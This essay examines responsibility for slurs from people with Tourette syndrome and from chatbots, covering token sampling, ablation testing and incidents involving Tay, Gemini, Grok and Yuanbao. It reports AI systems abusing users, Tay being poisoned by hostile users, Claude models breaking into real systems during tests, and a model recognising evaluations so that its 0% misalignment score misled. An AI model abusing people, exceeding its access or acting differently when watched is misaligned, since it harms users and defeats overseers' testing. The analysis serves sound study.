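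Marques thinks that these hearers mistook a harmless utterance for an act of contempt, and that their anger would have been fitting if they had been right. She adds that the reaction tends to be milder than the reaction to a real slur. When an aide to the mayor of Washington used an old word for "stingy" in 1999 and a colleague took it for a slur, the chairman of the NAACP defended the aide. But the Californian students knew which word they had heard, since their letter described it as Chinese and accused the lecturer of negligence. Confusion about the word therefore cannot explain their distress, which supports Stojnić and Lepore's view.

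If Stojnić and Lepore are right, a slur should sting whether a bigot, a person with coprolalia or a chatbot produces it, as long as it is clearly audible or legible. Garbling the word should reduce the sting. People with coprolalia who soften their words with euphemisms may therefore spare their hearers some of it, and a company that replaces some of a slur's letters with asterisks may do the same for its users.

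Stojnić and Lepore explain only the sting, however. The same word is worse from a colleague who means it than from a stranger with a tic, because the colleague's victim also learns that someone she works with despises her. Expressivists explain this further injury well, and their explanation is compatible with Stojnić and Lepore's. A disclaimer, if believed, can persuade people that the speaker doesn't despise them, but the word will still have stung. Zeman (2025), in *The harms of non-derogatory uses of slurs and the Potential Normalization Argument*, observes that both experiments and armchair reflection show that even non-derogatory uses of slurs cause harm.

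### Expressing contempt and causing hurt

In *No Harm, Still Foul*, DiFranco and Morgan (2023) distinguish the act of expressing an attitude with a slur from the psychological effect the slur causes, and argue that the act can be wrong without the effect. They imagine a bigot who mutters a slur when he is alone and is already so prejudiced that saying it cannot make him worse. He hurts nobody, yet he seems to do something wrong. They explain this by arguing that some attitudes are morally defective in themselves, and that expressing one is wrong unless something more important justifies it.

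In the reverse case, a coprolalic slur hurts people although the speaker may have expressed nothing. Whether he did depends on what "express" means. DiFranco and Morgan borrow three senses from the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Dorit Bar-On. In the semantic sense, a sentence expresses the thought it conventionally puts into words. In the causal sense, behaviour expresses the state of mind that caused it, as a wince expresses pain. In the action sense, a person expresses an attitude by intentionally doing something, and DiFranco and Morgan require him both to manifest the attitude and to endorse it. They think only this last sense matters when judging whether someone has done wrong. A Freudian slip, which reveals an attitude the speaker did not intend to voice, seems unobjectionable to them.

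The viewers who doubted Davidson believed that his slur expressed contempt in the causal sense. The clinical evidence gives them little support. Even if some buried prejudice had helped cause him to say the word, he would not have endorsed it, and on DiFranco and Morgan's account he would have done nothing wrong by uttering it. The prejudice would reflect badly on him, but he would not have insulted anyone.

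On the same account, a chatbot's lack of feelings is not enough to excuse its slurs. DiFranco and Morgan discuss a man without prejudice who uses slurs to fit in with racist friends. They think he expresses contempt he does not feel, just as a liar asserts what he does not believe, and that this is still wrong. A speaker who can endorse an attitude in public therefore cannot excuse himself by saying that he lacks it. A company that says its chatbot has no beliefs or feelings has shown at most that the chatbot is not a sincere bigot. To show that the chatbot expressed nothing, the company must also argue that the chatbot cannot commit itself to anything.

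DiFranco and Morgan also propose a test that does not depend on knowing what the speaker was thinking. They say we can condemn a slurring act if we know that a member of the target group could reasonably perceive it as expressing a morally objectionable attitude. Someone who heard Davidson and didn't know about his condition could reasonably have perceived his shout this way, although by DiFranco and Morgan's own definition he expressed nothing. The test and the definition are compatible if what counts as reasonable depends on what the hearer knows. The test is meant to put the burden of proof on the speaker, and a person with a long-standing diagnosis can meet that burden. A company has no diagnosis to point to, so it would have to explain how its model came to produce the slur.

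### Taking a slur back

Saying "I take that back" is enough to retract a false claim that John ate all the biscuits, but Marques argues that it is not enough after a slur. Following the philosopher Caponetto, she holds that a retraction undoes the commitments that earlier words created, but does not erase the words or their effect on hearers. A person who used a slur has committed himself to contempt, which is a moral wrong, and Marques thinks he can undo that commitment with a genuine apology that accepts blame. "I'm sorry your wallet was stolen" is not such an apology, because it expresses regret without accepting blame.

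Speakers can retract only commitments they have made. In 2020 the Uruguayan footballer Edinson Cavani, then at Manchester United, thanked a fan on Instagram with a Spanish word that is affectionate in Uruguay. The English football authorities treated it as a racial remark. Cavani deleted the post, apologised and accepted a three-match ban. Marques thinks the retraction failed because Cavani was trying to take back a derogation he had never performed.

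If a person with coprolalia apologised as though he had meant a slur, he would make the same error, and might make people more suspicious that he had meant it. He can still sincerely regret the hurt and apologise for any choices he made that added to it.

On Marques's account, someone other than the speaker can retract what was said. A journal can retract an author's paper, and she describes a British head teacher who apologised on his school's behalf after a teacher mentioned a slur while warning pupils not to mispronounce the name of an African country. A company can likewise withdraw what its chatbot wrote and apologise for its own part in producing it, without first deciding whether the chatbot had any commitment to undo.

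### What a tic reveals about a person

Philosophers had generally assumed that people with Tourette syndrome are not responsible for their tics. In *Moral responsibility and Tourette syndrome*, Schroeder (2005) thinks they assumed this largely because they did not know that people with the syndrome often experience their tics as freely chosen and responsive to reasons. The partly voluntary character of tics poses a problem because it still seems wrong to judge a tic as one would judge the same act in somebody else.

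Bervoets, Kampen and Hens (2022), in *Exculpation and Stigma in Tourette Syndrome*, recount the pair of cases on which he builds his argument. Sarah and Dale behave in exactly the same way. Sarah does so because she has Tourette syndrome, which Schroeder describes as a deficit of inhibition located in the basal ganglia. Dale does so because he picked up bad habits in childhood. Most people would blame Dale and not Sarah. From there the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

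1. Sarah is moved to tic, and in some sense she chooses to.
2. On the standard theory, to desire something is to be moved to bring it about.
3. So, on the standard theory, Sarah desires to do what she does, and her behaviour should reflect on her as Dale's reflects on him.
4. Her behaviour does not reflect on her in that way.
5. So the standard theory is false, and a person can be moved to do something without desiring it.

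Schroeder thinks that the neurology of the syndrome makes this conclusion reasonable. In a later book, *In Praise of Desire*, Arpaly and Schroeder describe desires as brain states that commonly cause impulses to act but also shape a person's feelings, attention and learning. Davidson had the impulse to insult two Black actors, but he was mortified when the insult reached them. If he had wanted to insult them, one would expect him to have been pleased.

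Someone who accepts the standard theory could reject step 4 and insist that Sarah's tic reflects on her at least a little. The contrast between Sarah and Dale is also sharper than in real life. Bervoets and colleagues point to evidence that biological and social causes are entangled in Tourette syndrome, so an actual patient may resemble both. If many coprolalic utterances are functional, as Müller-Vahl and colleagues proposed, the contrast fits those patients even less well.

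Bervoets and colleagues put a version of the two cases to 221 people, asking them to imagine a classmate who keeps clearing his throat during lessons and to rate his blame from 1 to 5. The average rating fell from 2.67 to 1.3 among participants who were then told that this was a tic caused by how his brain works. Those who heard that it was a habit from his upbringing blamed him more. A later explanation that combined biology and environment did not increase the blame. The survey supports Schroeder's claim about how people judge such cases, though throat-clearing is a mild offence and people may be less forgiving of a slur.

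Gorman reaches a similar verdict in *The Minimal Approval Account of Attributability* without a new theory of desire. In Gorman's sense, an act is attributable to a person if it comes from the person's own agency and so can "speak for" them. The test is whether the person would, on reflection, approve at least slightly of acting on the motive for some purpose besides getting rid of it. Someone who utters slurs for the joy of harming minorities passes the test, so his slurs are attributable to him. Someone with Tourette syndrome who utters the same words only to end an unbearable urge does not pass, even though he chose to give in.

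Gorman's test can also separate one aspect of an act from another. Suppose a person can either shout something offensive now, when one person will hear it, or hold out for five minutes and shout it when two people will. If he shouts now, his choice of when to shout is attributable to him and deserves praise, but the offensive remark is not attributable to him.

The test offers less protection to the patients in Grycz and Janik's Polish study, who rarely felt less tense after their inappropriate behaviour. If they had no urge to relieve, we would have to ask whether they would approve of the behaviour on reflection, and some of them might.

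### Answering for what one did not mean

Attributability concerns what an act reveals about someone, while accountability concerns what others may demand of them, such as an explanation, an apology, compensation or a promise to take more care. The two often go together, but a person can be accountable for something that reveals nothing about his character. If a careful owner's dog gets loose and kills a neighbour's chickens, the neighbour can reasonably expect him to pay for them without thinking worse of him or showing that the dog meant harm.

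By the same reasoning, a person with coprolalia may owe strangers an explanation, though not a confession. Masotti and Conway (2024) describe the difficulty of explaining in *When Do People Have an Obligation Not to Tic?* If he says that the urge overpowered him, others may see him as a mechanism without the control that responsibility requires. But he cannot take responsibility for the shout as an intentional act, because it was not one. Bervoets and colleagues cite research on other psychiatric conditions in which biological explanations reduced blame but made people seem more dangerous and unpredictable.

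A company that calls its chatbot a mechanism does not face this problem, since it is not asking anyone to go on treating the chatbot as a person. But anyone who wants an answer for the chatbot's words will then turn to the company. On Gorman's account, a creature must be able to form desires about its own desires, which is why a dog's behaviour cannot be attributable to it in the way a person's can. If language models also lack this capacity, nothing they write is attributable to them, and whoever wants an answer for it must likewise turn to people.

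### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

Whether a chatbot can assert anything depends on what assertion requires. If a speaker must intend hearers to form a belief, and a chatbot has no intentions, then it asserts nothing, like a parrot. If assertion is defined by its social role, chatbots may qualify. Developers train them to give accurate answers, users rely on those answers and challenge them, and the chatbots give reasons or correct themselves. If that is enough, chatbots make assertions regardless of what goes on inside them.

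The main objection to this generous view is that people who assert something risk their own standing. A doctor who gives false advice can lose her reputation and her licence. When a chatbot gives false advice, users may stop trusting it and the developer may retrain it, but it is hard to say what the chatbot itself has lost. One compromise is to compare its statements to a small child's, which adults question and correct as though they were full assertions before the child understands what it means to stand by one's word.

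One can also treat the conversation as make-believe, in which the Assistant is a character who asserts things inside a story. This fits the persona account of Marks and colleagues, and it naturally describes the vending-machine manager who promised to turn up in a blazer. But it is a poor description of a conversation in which someone asks how many tablets are safe to take, because she is not playing a game and may act on the answer.

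The generous view seems right about why people are entitled to complain when a chatbot misleads them, but the objection also seems right that the chatbot cannot be the one who answers the complaint. The objection also applies to slurs, because a system that cannot take responsibility for a statement of fact presumably cannot do so for an expression of contempt.

Even if the chatbot asserts nothing, its output may still be somebody's speech. When an airline uses a chatbot to tell customers about refunds, the airline is plausibly speaking through it, as it would through a printed notice. When a user asks for an insulting poem and posts it under his own name, the insult is his. A slur that neither the company nor the user wanted is harder to attribute, because nobody used the model to say it. It may be nobody's speech, but people still chose to build the model, release it to the public and keep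 it running, and they can be asked about those choices.

### Who has had to answer so far

Courts have begun to address who is responsible for a chatbot's words, though in cases about false statements and other harms, not slurs. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer had received wrong information about bereavement fares from the chatbot on the airline's website. The airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

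OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, won a defamation case in Georgia in May 2025. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued over ChatGPT output, shown to a journalist, that falsely described the host as accused of embezzlement. The court found that the journalist had seen warnings about errors and had not believed the claim, that the host had not shown OpenAI to be negligent, and that he had no damages to recover. These grounds concerned the reader's understanding, the company's conduct and the harm done, not whether ChatGPT believed what it wrote. The result might have been different if the journalist had believed the claim and the company had been careless.

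In the same month, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida considered a suit by the mother of a teenager who had killed himself after long exchanges with a company's chatbots. The company argued that the chatbots' output was constitutionally protected speech. The judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech, and she let claims about the product's design proceed. If a company persuades a court that its chatbot's output is not speech, it may therefore lose a free-speech defence.

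A company would also keep its duties if it showed that its model does have beliefs. Employers commonly answer for what their staff do at work, even though staff have beliefs of their own. Whether or not the model has beliefs, people can fairly ask the developer how it trained and tested the model, and ask the business that deploys it what instructions and filters it added and how quickly it acted on complaints. A broadcaster or website that repeats the output makes a further choice, as the BBC did when it aired a slur that its staff could have cut.

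A warning that a chatbot makes mistakes, like the one that helped OpenAI in Georgia, would do little against a slur. It gives readers a reason to doubt what the chatbot says about a radio host. But a slur against a reader's own group can hurt her without her believing anything it says, and she has already read it by the time she remembers the warning.

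## How a language model comes to produce an offensive sentence

When a chatbot insults someone, the company behind it usually excuses the model by citing a cause, such as malicious users or a faulty update. Whether the excuse works depends on how the sentence came about, starting with how the software picks each token.

### From scores to a sentence

At every step, the network gives each token in its vocabulary a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

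pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

In the formula, zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature, a setting the operator usually chooses. The lower it is, the wider the gaps in probability between likely and unlikely tokens.

Suppose a user has thanked a chatbot and its reply so far is "You are". To keep the example small, suppose also that only three tokens could come next, although a real vocabulary has tens of thousands or more. "Welcome" has a score of 9, "right" has 8, and an insulting word has 2. At temperature 1, "welcome" has a probability of 73%, "right" has 27%, and the insult has about one chance in 1,500. The insult's chance rises to one in 54 at temperature 2 and falls to one in 1.4 million at temperature 0.5. The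 software then draws a token at random, using the probabilities for whichever temperature is set.

Rounding aside, the insult and every other word that the model can spell out of its tokens have a probability above zero, because e raised to any power is greater than zero. Only the sampling software can rule a word out. Many operators set it to discard unlikely tokens before it picks one, for example by keeping just enough of the most likely tokens to make up 95% of the probability. In the example, this would remove the insult. But in a conversation where the insult was one of the more likely continuations, it would be kept. So if an insult appears despite a cut-off, it was not a remote possibility at that point in the text.

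Post-training changes the scores. Suppose it lowers the insult's score by 10, from 2 to −8. At temperature 1, this divides the odds of the insult by exp(10), or about 22,000, so they fall from 1 to 1,500 to 1 to 33 million. A service that writes a hundred million replies a day, each with one point where the insult could appear, would still produce it about three times a day, and any recipient may post a screenshot.

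Even after post-training, the score a model gives an insult depends on the conversation. The network computes new scores from the text at each step, and developers can only train it to give the insult a low score in the kinds of conversation they thought to include. In an unusual conversation, the score may be much higher. Developers also have good reason to keep the model able to interpret and produce the word, because otherwise it could not translate a hateful letter or help a moderator decide whether to remove a post. They could block particular tokens, but many slurs are split into tokens that also occur in harmless words, and a cruel message can consist entirely of everyday words.

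Long insults occur because the software feeds each token back into the network. After a few hostile words, more hostility becomes likely, since abuse in the training text tends to continue once it has started. If each token of a 20-token insult instead had one chance in 1,000 regardless of the others, the whole message would have one chance in 10⁶⁰, and nobody would ever see it. An unlucky draw may therefore explain how an abusive message starts, but the rest depends on what the network has learned about how such messages continue.

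### Finding the cause by removing things

A language model produces a slur by the same token-by-token procedure as a birthday greeting, so the procedure doesn't explain why the model produced the slur. To find the cause, engineers can change one thing and run the model again, which is called an ablation. A company that has kept its logs can restore the exact text that preceded an insult, delete one element and generate a thousand new replies, which no clinician can do with a patient.

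Often the user asked for the offensive words. A historian may want a quotation from a Nazi newspaper, and other people want the abuse itself. In March 2026, users of the social media platform X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for "vulgar" comments about football clubs. Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters sickening, says government* (2026) reports that Grok falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, which led to the deaths of 97 fans. X began an investigation, as Vurley (2026) reported in *X investigating after 'offensive Grok posts'*. One can test whether the request led to the abuse by asking about the same topic without asking for vulgarity. If Grok then discusses Hillsborough accurately, the request explains why the abuse appeared, but not why Grok complied, since another assistant might have refused.

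A user or an operator can also give the model a role, such as a bigoted uncle in a sketch. To test whether the role explains the contempt in a reply, one can ask the default assistant the same question. If its reply is also contemptuous, the role cannot be the only source of the contempt.

Sometimes the offensive words come from someone else. If someone inserted the start of the reply, known as a prefill, one could test for this by deleting the inserted text and letting the model begin the reply itself. Other people's words can also enter a reply through documents and web pages. In July 2025, xAI found that its new model, Grok 4, searched the internet when users asked for its surname, because it had none. The searches turned up a viral joke in which an earlier Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", according to a company statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Removing the search results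 from the model's input would show whether the name had any other source.

An operator's instructions can also produce offensive output. Operators usually place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of every conversation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. One user who asked about a baseball pitcher's pay received an answer that did not mention baseball. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt. Deleting the suspect instruction and asking the baseball question again would test whether the instruction caused the reply.

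If a model is offensive because of its training data, removing parts of the conversation will not reveal the cause. To test for it, one would have to train the model again without the suspect data, which is rarely affordable, or give the same text to an earlier version or to another company's model. In June 2025 Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", which he planned to use in training Grok. Czopek found numerous falsehoods among the replies, including a claim that second-hand smoke isn't real. If a model trained on such replies repeated them in answer to a neutral question, changing the prompt would not show where they had come from.

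Finally, an insult may come up by chance in an ordinary conversation, where the only factor left to remove is the random selection of words. The company can run the same conversation many times and count the insults. It can fairly call an insult rare if one appears in a million replies. If one appears in every fifty, something in the conversation is making insults likely, and engineers can find it by deleting parts of the conversation and running it again.

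Training and prompting usually work together to produce an offensive sentence, and when they do, it would not have appeared without both. A request or an instruction can only bring out what training has made available, so showing that a prompt triggered an insult does not show that training played no part. An insult that nobody asked for is better evidence about the model than one written to order, but the model contributed something in both cases. When companies explain an offensive output, they tend to cite the prompt rather than the training.

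### Tay, 2016

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its replies to particular users. Within a day it had become "a holocaust-denying racist", in the words of the BBC's *Tay*. It had posted more than 96,000 tweets by the time Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

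Microsoft apologized two days after launching Tay, in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He wrote that the tweets "do not represent who we are or what we stand for", nor how Microsoft had designed Tay. He thus disowned the tweets on the company's behalf but left open whether they represented Tay. Lee also admitted a "critical oversight" and took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack. Microsoft took Tay offline, began working on the vulnerability and promised to bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious users.

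The attack on Tay explains some of its tweets better than others. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began by parroting users and went on to generate racially and politically charged posts of its own. The parroted words were the users', and Tay would not have posted them without the users' messages. But Tay had probably learned from the abuse by the time it composed its own posts, in which case it would have continued posting abuse even if Microsoft had banned every attacker that evening.

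The BBC reasonably summarized Microsoft's position as being that Tay's views came from nurture, not nature. But most human bigots also acquired their views from those around them, and people still consider them bigots. So the attack supports Microsoft's claim that its designers did not want the tweets, but it does not show that by the end of that day Tay had no tendency to produce more of them.

The vulnerability is also hard to separate from the design, because a chatbot that learns from whoever talks to it will learn from hostile people too. Lee conceded that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people". Developers of today's chatbots generally keep the network fixed while it talks to the public, so hostile users can change only the text it responds to. A company that now blames malicious users has to explain why the model responded to them as it did, because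 it cannot say that they retrained the model while talking to it.

### Gemini, November 2024

Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the difficulties ageing adults face. VICE reported that his last prompt was a true-or-false question about households headed by grandparents. Gemini replied with a short message, addressed to him in particular, that called him worthless and a burden on society and asked him to die. He told CBS News that it had scared him for more than a day (*Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*). He also worried about what such a message might do to someone alone and already thinking of self-harm.

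Google told CBS News that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses" and that this was an example. It said the reply had violated its policies and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones, but did not specify what action. Google told the Australian magazine Information Age, for its article *Please die Google's AI abuses grad student*, that this was "an isolated incident, specific to this conversation". It said it was working to stop people from sharing or continuing the conversation while it investigated.

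Neither statement names a cause. Some Reddit users suspected Reddy of manipulating Gemini, which he denied. Al-Sibai noted that Google did not blame him. But Google did not answer CBS News' questions about whether users could manipulate Gemini into such a reply.

The message that Google called "non-sensical" was grammatical, coherent and unmistakably aimed at its reader. Google may have meant that it made no sense as an answer to a question about grandparents, which is true, but that does not explain the hostility. The word also leads readers to think of the message as noise, when most of its words must have been quite likely once the model had produced the first few.

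Two academics offered Information Age partial explanations. Niusha Shafiabady thought that Gemini had failed to answer the question and had produced text based on the conversation's negative theme. Toby Walsh pointed out that much human communication follows formulas, which machines learn to reproduce without deeply understanding them. Both suggestions fit the way a model generates text. The troubles of old age are a topic closely related to burdens on society, and the message was repetitive, like a stock denunciation. But many other students have presumably asked Gemini about ageing without being told to die, so the theme can be only part of the cause.

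Google could have tested its claim that the incident was isolated by rerunning the conversation and counting the hostile replies, but it gave the press no figure. Outsiders could try this too, because Reddy's sister had posted a link to the conversation. PPC Land's *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self-harm* collects X posts by people who continued the conversation and received more abuse. One of them said this happened "pretty often". This evidence is weak because it comes from strangers' screenshots, and because at least some of these people were adding to a text that already contained the hostile message, which would make further hostility likely anyway. A proper test would go back to the homework question and generate the reply again.

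If rerunning the conversation very rarely produced the reply, that would support Google, since a reply that appears once in a billion runs reveals little about how Gemini usually treats people. If the rate was high, "specific to this conversation" would mean that Gemini regularly abused a user who had only asked for help with his homework. In either case, no known request, role or planted text explains the reply. That leaves Gemini's training and the randomness of sampling, so Google's account does not support the idea that the fault lay outside the model. Preventing people from continuing that conversation would also not prevent abusive replies in others.

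### Grok, July 2025

X users can tag Grok in a post to get a public reply. On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend, according to Czopek, the company added a line to its published instructions telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. It also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's house and sexually assaulting him. xAI froze the account that evening.

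Musk's first explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July, xAI apologized for what it called "horrific behavior" and gave a much fuller account. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought a set of discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours. According to the statement, which Willison quotes at length, xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines responsible and identified three. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct; another, to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering; and the third, to reply like a human and be engaging.

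xAI's view was that these lines had steered Grok "to ignore its core values" and to reinforce whatever hate speech was already in a thread. It removed the old code and restructured the system. It also turned the account back on as it published the explanation, according to Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*.

In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, replied to three members of Congress who had complained, in a letter that Jewish Insider obtained. She called the incident "a bug, plain and simple", and attributed the posts to the update rather than to "the underlying Grok language model itself". She wrote that the model had "remained unaffected throughout" and that nobody had altered its parameters, training data or fine-tuning. She added that xAI had introduced further tests before release.

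Lim's letter is an unusually explicit claim that a model was not at fault, and it is better supported than Google's statements because xAI ran a relevant experiment. If the posts stopped when engineers deleted the three lines, the lines were part of the cause. Instructions can have a large effect. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". A model's words are also weaker evidence about the model when it produces them under such instructions.

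But the three lines do not mention Jews, Hitler or race, so something else must have led Grok from telling it like it is to praising Hitler. xAI says that users did, and that Grok matched them as instructed. This is plausible for replies in threads that were already full of Nazi material. It is less convincing for the best-known exchange, in which an account with a Jewish surname had called the children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists" and Grok replied with an antisemitic catchphrase about such surnames. The account's post was vile but not antisemitic, and neither Czopek nor Jewish Insider quotes an earlier remark about the surname that Grok could have been reflecting. When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, the question was leading, but Grok named Hitler without being given the name. The historian Angus Johnston called the company's explanations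 "easily falsified", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*.

Lim's point that nobody had altered the model also counts against her argument. If so, the network that praised Hitler on Tuesday was the same one that had answered ordinary questions on Monday, and a few sentences of instruction were enough to change its behavior. The members of Congress had anticipated this in July, when they asked why a reasonable observer should not conclude that the posts reflected patterns in Grok's "training data and model weights".

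xAI described experiments that varied the instructions but kept the same model. To show that the model was not at fault, one would need to give the same three lines and the same threads to several other companies' models. If those also praised Hitler, the instructions would be mostly to blame. If they merely became rude, the difference would have to come from something in Grok.

Musk seems to have thought that something in Grok itself was at fault. On the day of the apology he posted that his team had spent hours trying to fix the problem by changing the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was entering "at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the underlying network, which Lim would declare unaffected a month later. *Bacon joins probe into Musk and Grok AI over allegations of antisemitism* (Wendling, 2025) quotes only part of the post, but reports it as a comment on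 Grok's offensive messages. If the post was about those messages, Musk and his head of legal affairs gave incompatible accounts.

Lim's word "unintended" needs a qualification too. The return of the old instructions may well have been an accident, but xAI had deliberately added a similar line a few days earlier. The company wanted Grok to be more ready to offend, even if it did not intend the posts about Hitler.

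### Yuanbao, January and February 2026

Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, has tens of millions of daily users. In early January 2026, one of them asked it to debug and change some code. Twice within two hours it insulted the user, telling them to get lost and calling one request dumb, according to The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026). The replies sounded so human that people on Chinese social media wondered whether an employee had typed them.

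Tencent checked its logs and found no sign of that. It also said the user "did nothing wrong to trigger this response", in EyeShenzhen's (2026) translation. The company apologised, attributed the replies to "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output" and promised to investigate and improve the model.

Six weeks later, Tencent had to apologise again. A man in Xi'an had asked Yuanbao for a festive picture on Chinese New Year's Eve. After he revised his request several times, Yuanbao produced a picture with an obscene insult about his mother in place of the greeting. This time Tencent blamed abnormal outputs in conversations with many turns and said it had corrected the problem, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026).

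Unlike xAI, Tencent did not claim that the model was blameless, and it ruled out both the user and its own staff, which left little else to blame. The probabilities come from the model's own scores, so calling an insult "low-probability" describes how rarely users should expect one but doesn't explain why the model produces it.

The January insults were also probably not independent chance events. Suppose each reply from Yuanbao had a one-in-a-million chance of being abusive, whatever came before it, and a typical user received fifty replies in two hours. Then about 40,000 users would be insulted once in that time for every user insulted twice. TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) mentions screenshots from multiple users, but nothing on that scale, and The Star knew of no earlier reports.

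More probably, something in the user's session made abuse likely. If both insults came in the same conversation, the first may have helped cause the second, because it was still in the text the network was continuing. The wording also resembles what an impatient programmer might write to a beginner on a forum, so the model may have learned it from its training data. Tencent has the logs and could test whether the first insult contributed to the second by deleting the first and running the rest of the session again. Even if the second insult then disappeared, that would not explain the first.

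## What an offensive output shows about a model's dispositions

Tencent called Yuanbao's insults a "low-probability anomaly", but it gave neither the probability nor the range of conversations it applied to. Without both, nobody can tell how likely the next user is to be insulted. What a model tends to do is a separate question from whether it believes what it writes, and it is easier to answer, because anyone who can run the model enough times can count how often it produces insults.

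### Measuring a tendency

A language model's disposition, in the sense of a stable tendency, amounts to a rate. One picks a kind of output, such as a slur that nobody asked for, and a range of contexts, such as all the conversations that the public has with a chatbot in a month. The model's rate, r, is then:

r = Σ P(c) × P(slur | c)

Here P(c) is context c's share of the range, and P(slur | c) is the probability that the model produces a slur in that context. The sum covers every context in the range, but nobody can list them all, so a tester draws contexts at random, runs the model on each and counts the slurs.

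In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action, and ran each of 25 models 20 times on every dilemma. They measured a model's disposition towards empathy, for example, as the fraction of its replies that recommended the empathetic action. Even on dilemmas that split ten human raters evenly, a model's 20 replies agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. One reply to such a dilemma is therefore a good guide to what the model would advise the next person who asks.

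Twenty replies are far too few to estimate how often a model produces slurs, which are rare in any model that a company would release. A tester who sees no slur in 20 random conversations can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 14%. For larger samples, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of conversations, so it takes about three million conversations without a slur to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

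The measured rate of a behavior can depend heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models broke into other people's real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had put it online. Anthropic found three of the incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found four, or one in 120 million. The rate was lower because the later search included many transcripts from unrelated kinds of work, not because Claude had become safer. A company could make insults look rarer in the same way, by including many conversations that were unlikely to provoke them,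 such as requests for spreadsheet formulas.

An average rate also doesn't show which users receive the slurs. A chatbot that insults one user in a thousand at random has the same overall rate as one that insults everyone who writes in a particular dialect, if one user in a thousand writes in it. But the second chatbot is unusable for that group and polite to everyone else. To find this out, a tester has to measure the group's rate separately.

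A model's dispositions also depend on whether "the model" means the underlying network or the network running with particular instructions. Grok posted antisemitic content much more often with the three discarded lines in its instructions than without them. But the underlying network's tendency to praise Hitler under such instructions is itself a disposition, over a narrower range of contexts.

Finally, a rate measured in testing may not hold in public use. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on the inner workings of models, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. The model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. The 0% was accurate for conversations that looked like tests, unlike those the public has.

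### How much one slur proves

Suppose there are two chatbots, A and B. The figures that follow are invented to illustrate the reasoning. In ordinary conversations, A produces a slur once in 1,000 and B once in 1,000,000. Someone has one of the two, does not know which, and learns that it has produced a slur. How strongly this points to A depends on the likelihood ratio, here the probability of the evidence with A divided by its probability with B. The rule for using it is:

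odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The probability of at least one slur in n independent conversations is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, which gives the second row of the table. The other rows follow from the rates in a similar way, except the last, which assumes that both chatbots translate whatever users give them.

| What one learns | Probability if A | Probability if B | Which it favours |
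|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation, chosen at random, contains a slur | 0.001 | 0.000001 | A, by 1,000 to 1 |
| At least one slur turned up somewhere in a million conversations | almost 1 | 0.63 | A, by about 1.6 to 1 |
| A full count of a million conversations found exactly one slur | below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 0.37 | B, by more than 10⁴⁰⁰ to 1 |
| The chatbot wrote a slur in a translation that the user requested | about 1 | about 1 | neither |

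Suppose the person initially thought there was a 1% chance that he had A. If he opens one conversation at random and finds a slur, that chance rises to about 91%. If he hears only that someone got a slur out of the chatbot in a million conversations, it rises only from 1% to about 1.6%, although the slur and the screenshot may be identical in both cases.

The public nearly always learns about offensive chatbots in the weaker way. Users share the conversation in which a chatbot told a student to die, but not the millions in which it helped with homework. The screenshot shows only that the rate of offensive outputs is above zero, which was never in doubt. Journalists could make their stories much more informative by asking the company how many conversations it had searched and how many insults it had found. Although the headline would be the same, a complete count that found a single slur would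 be overwhelming evidence that the chatbot is the better one, as the third row shows.

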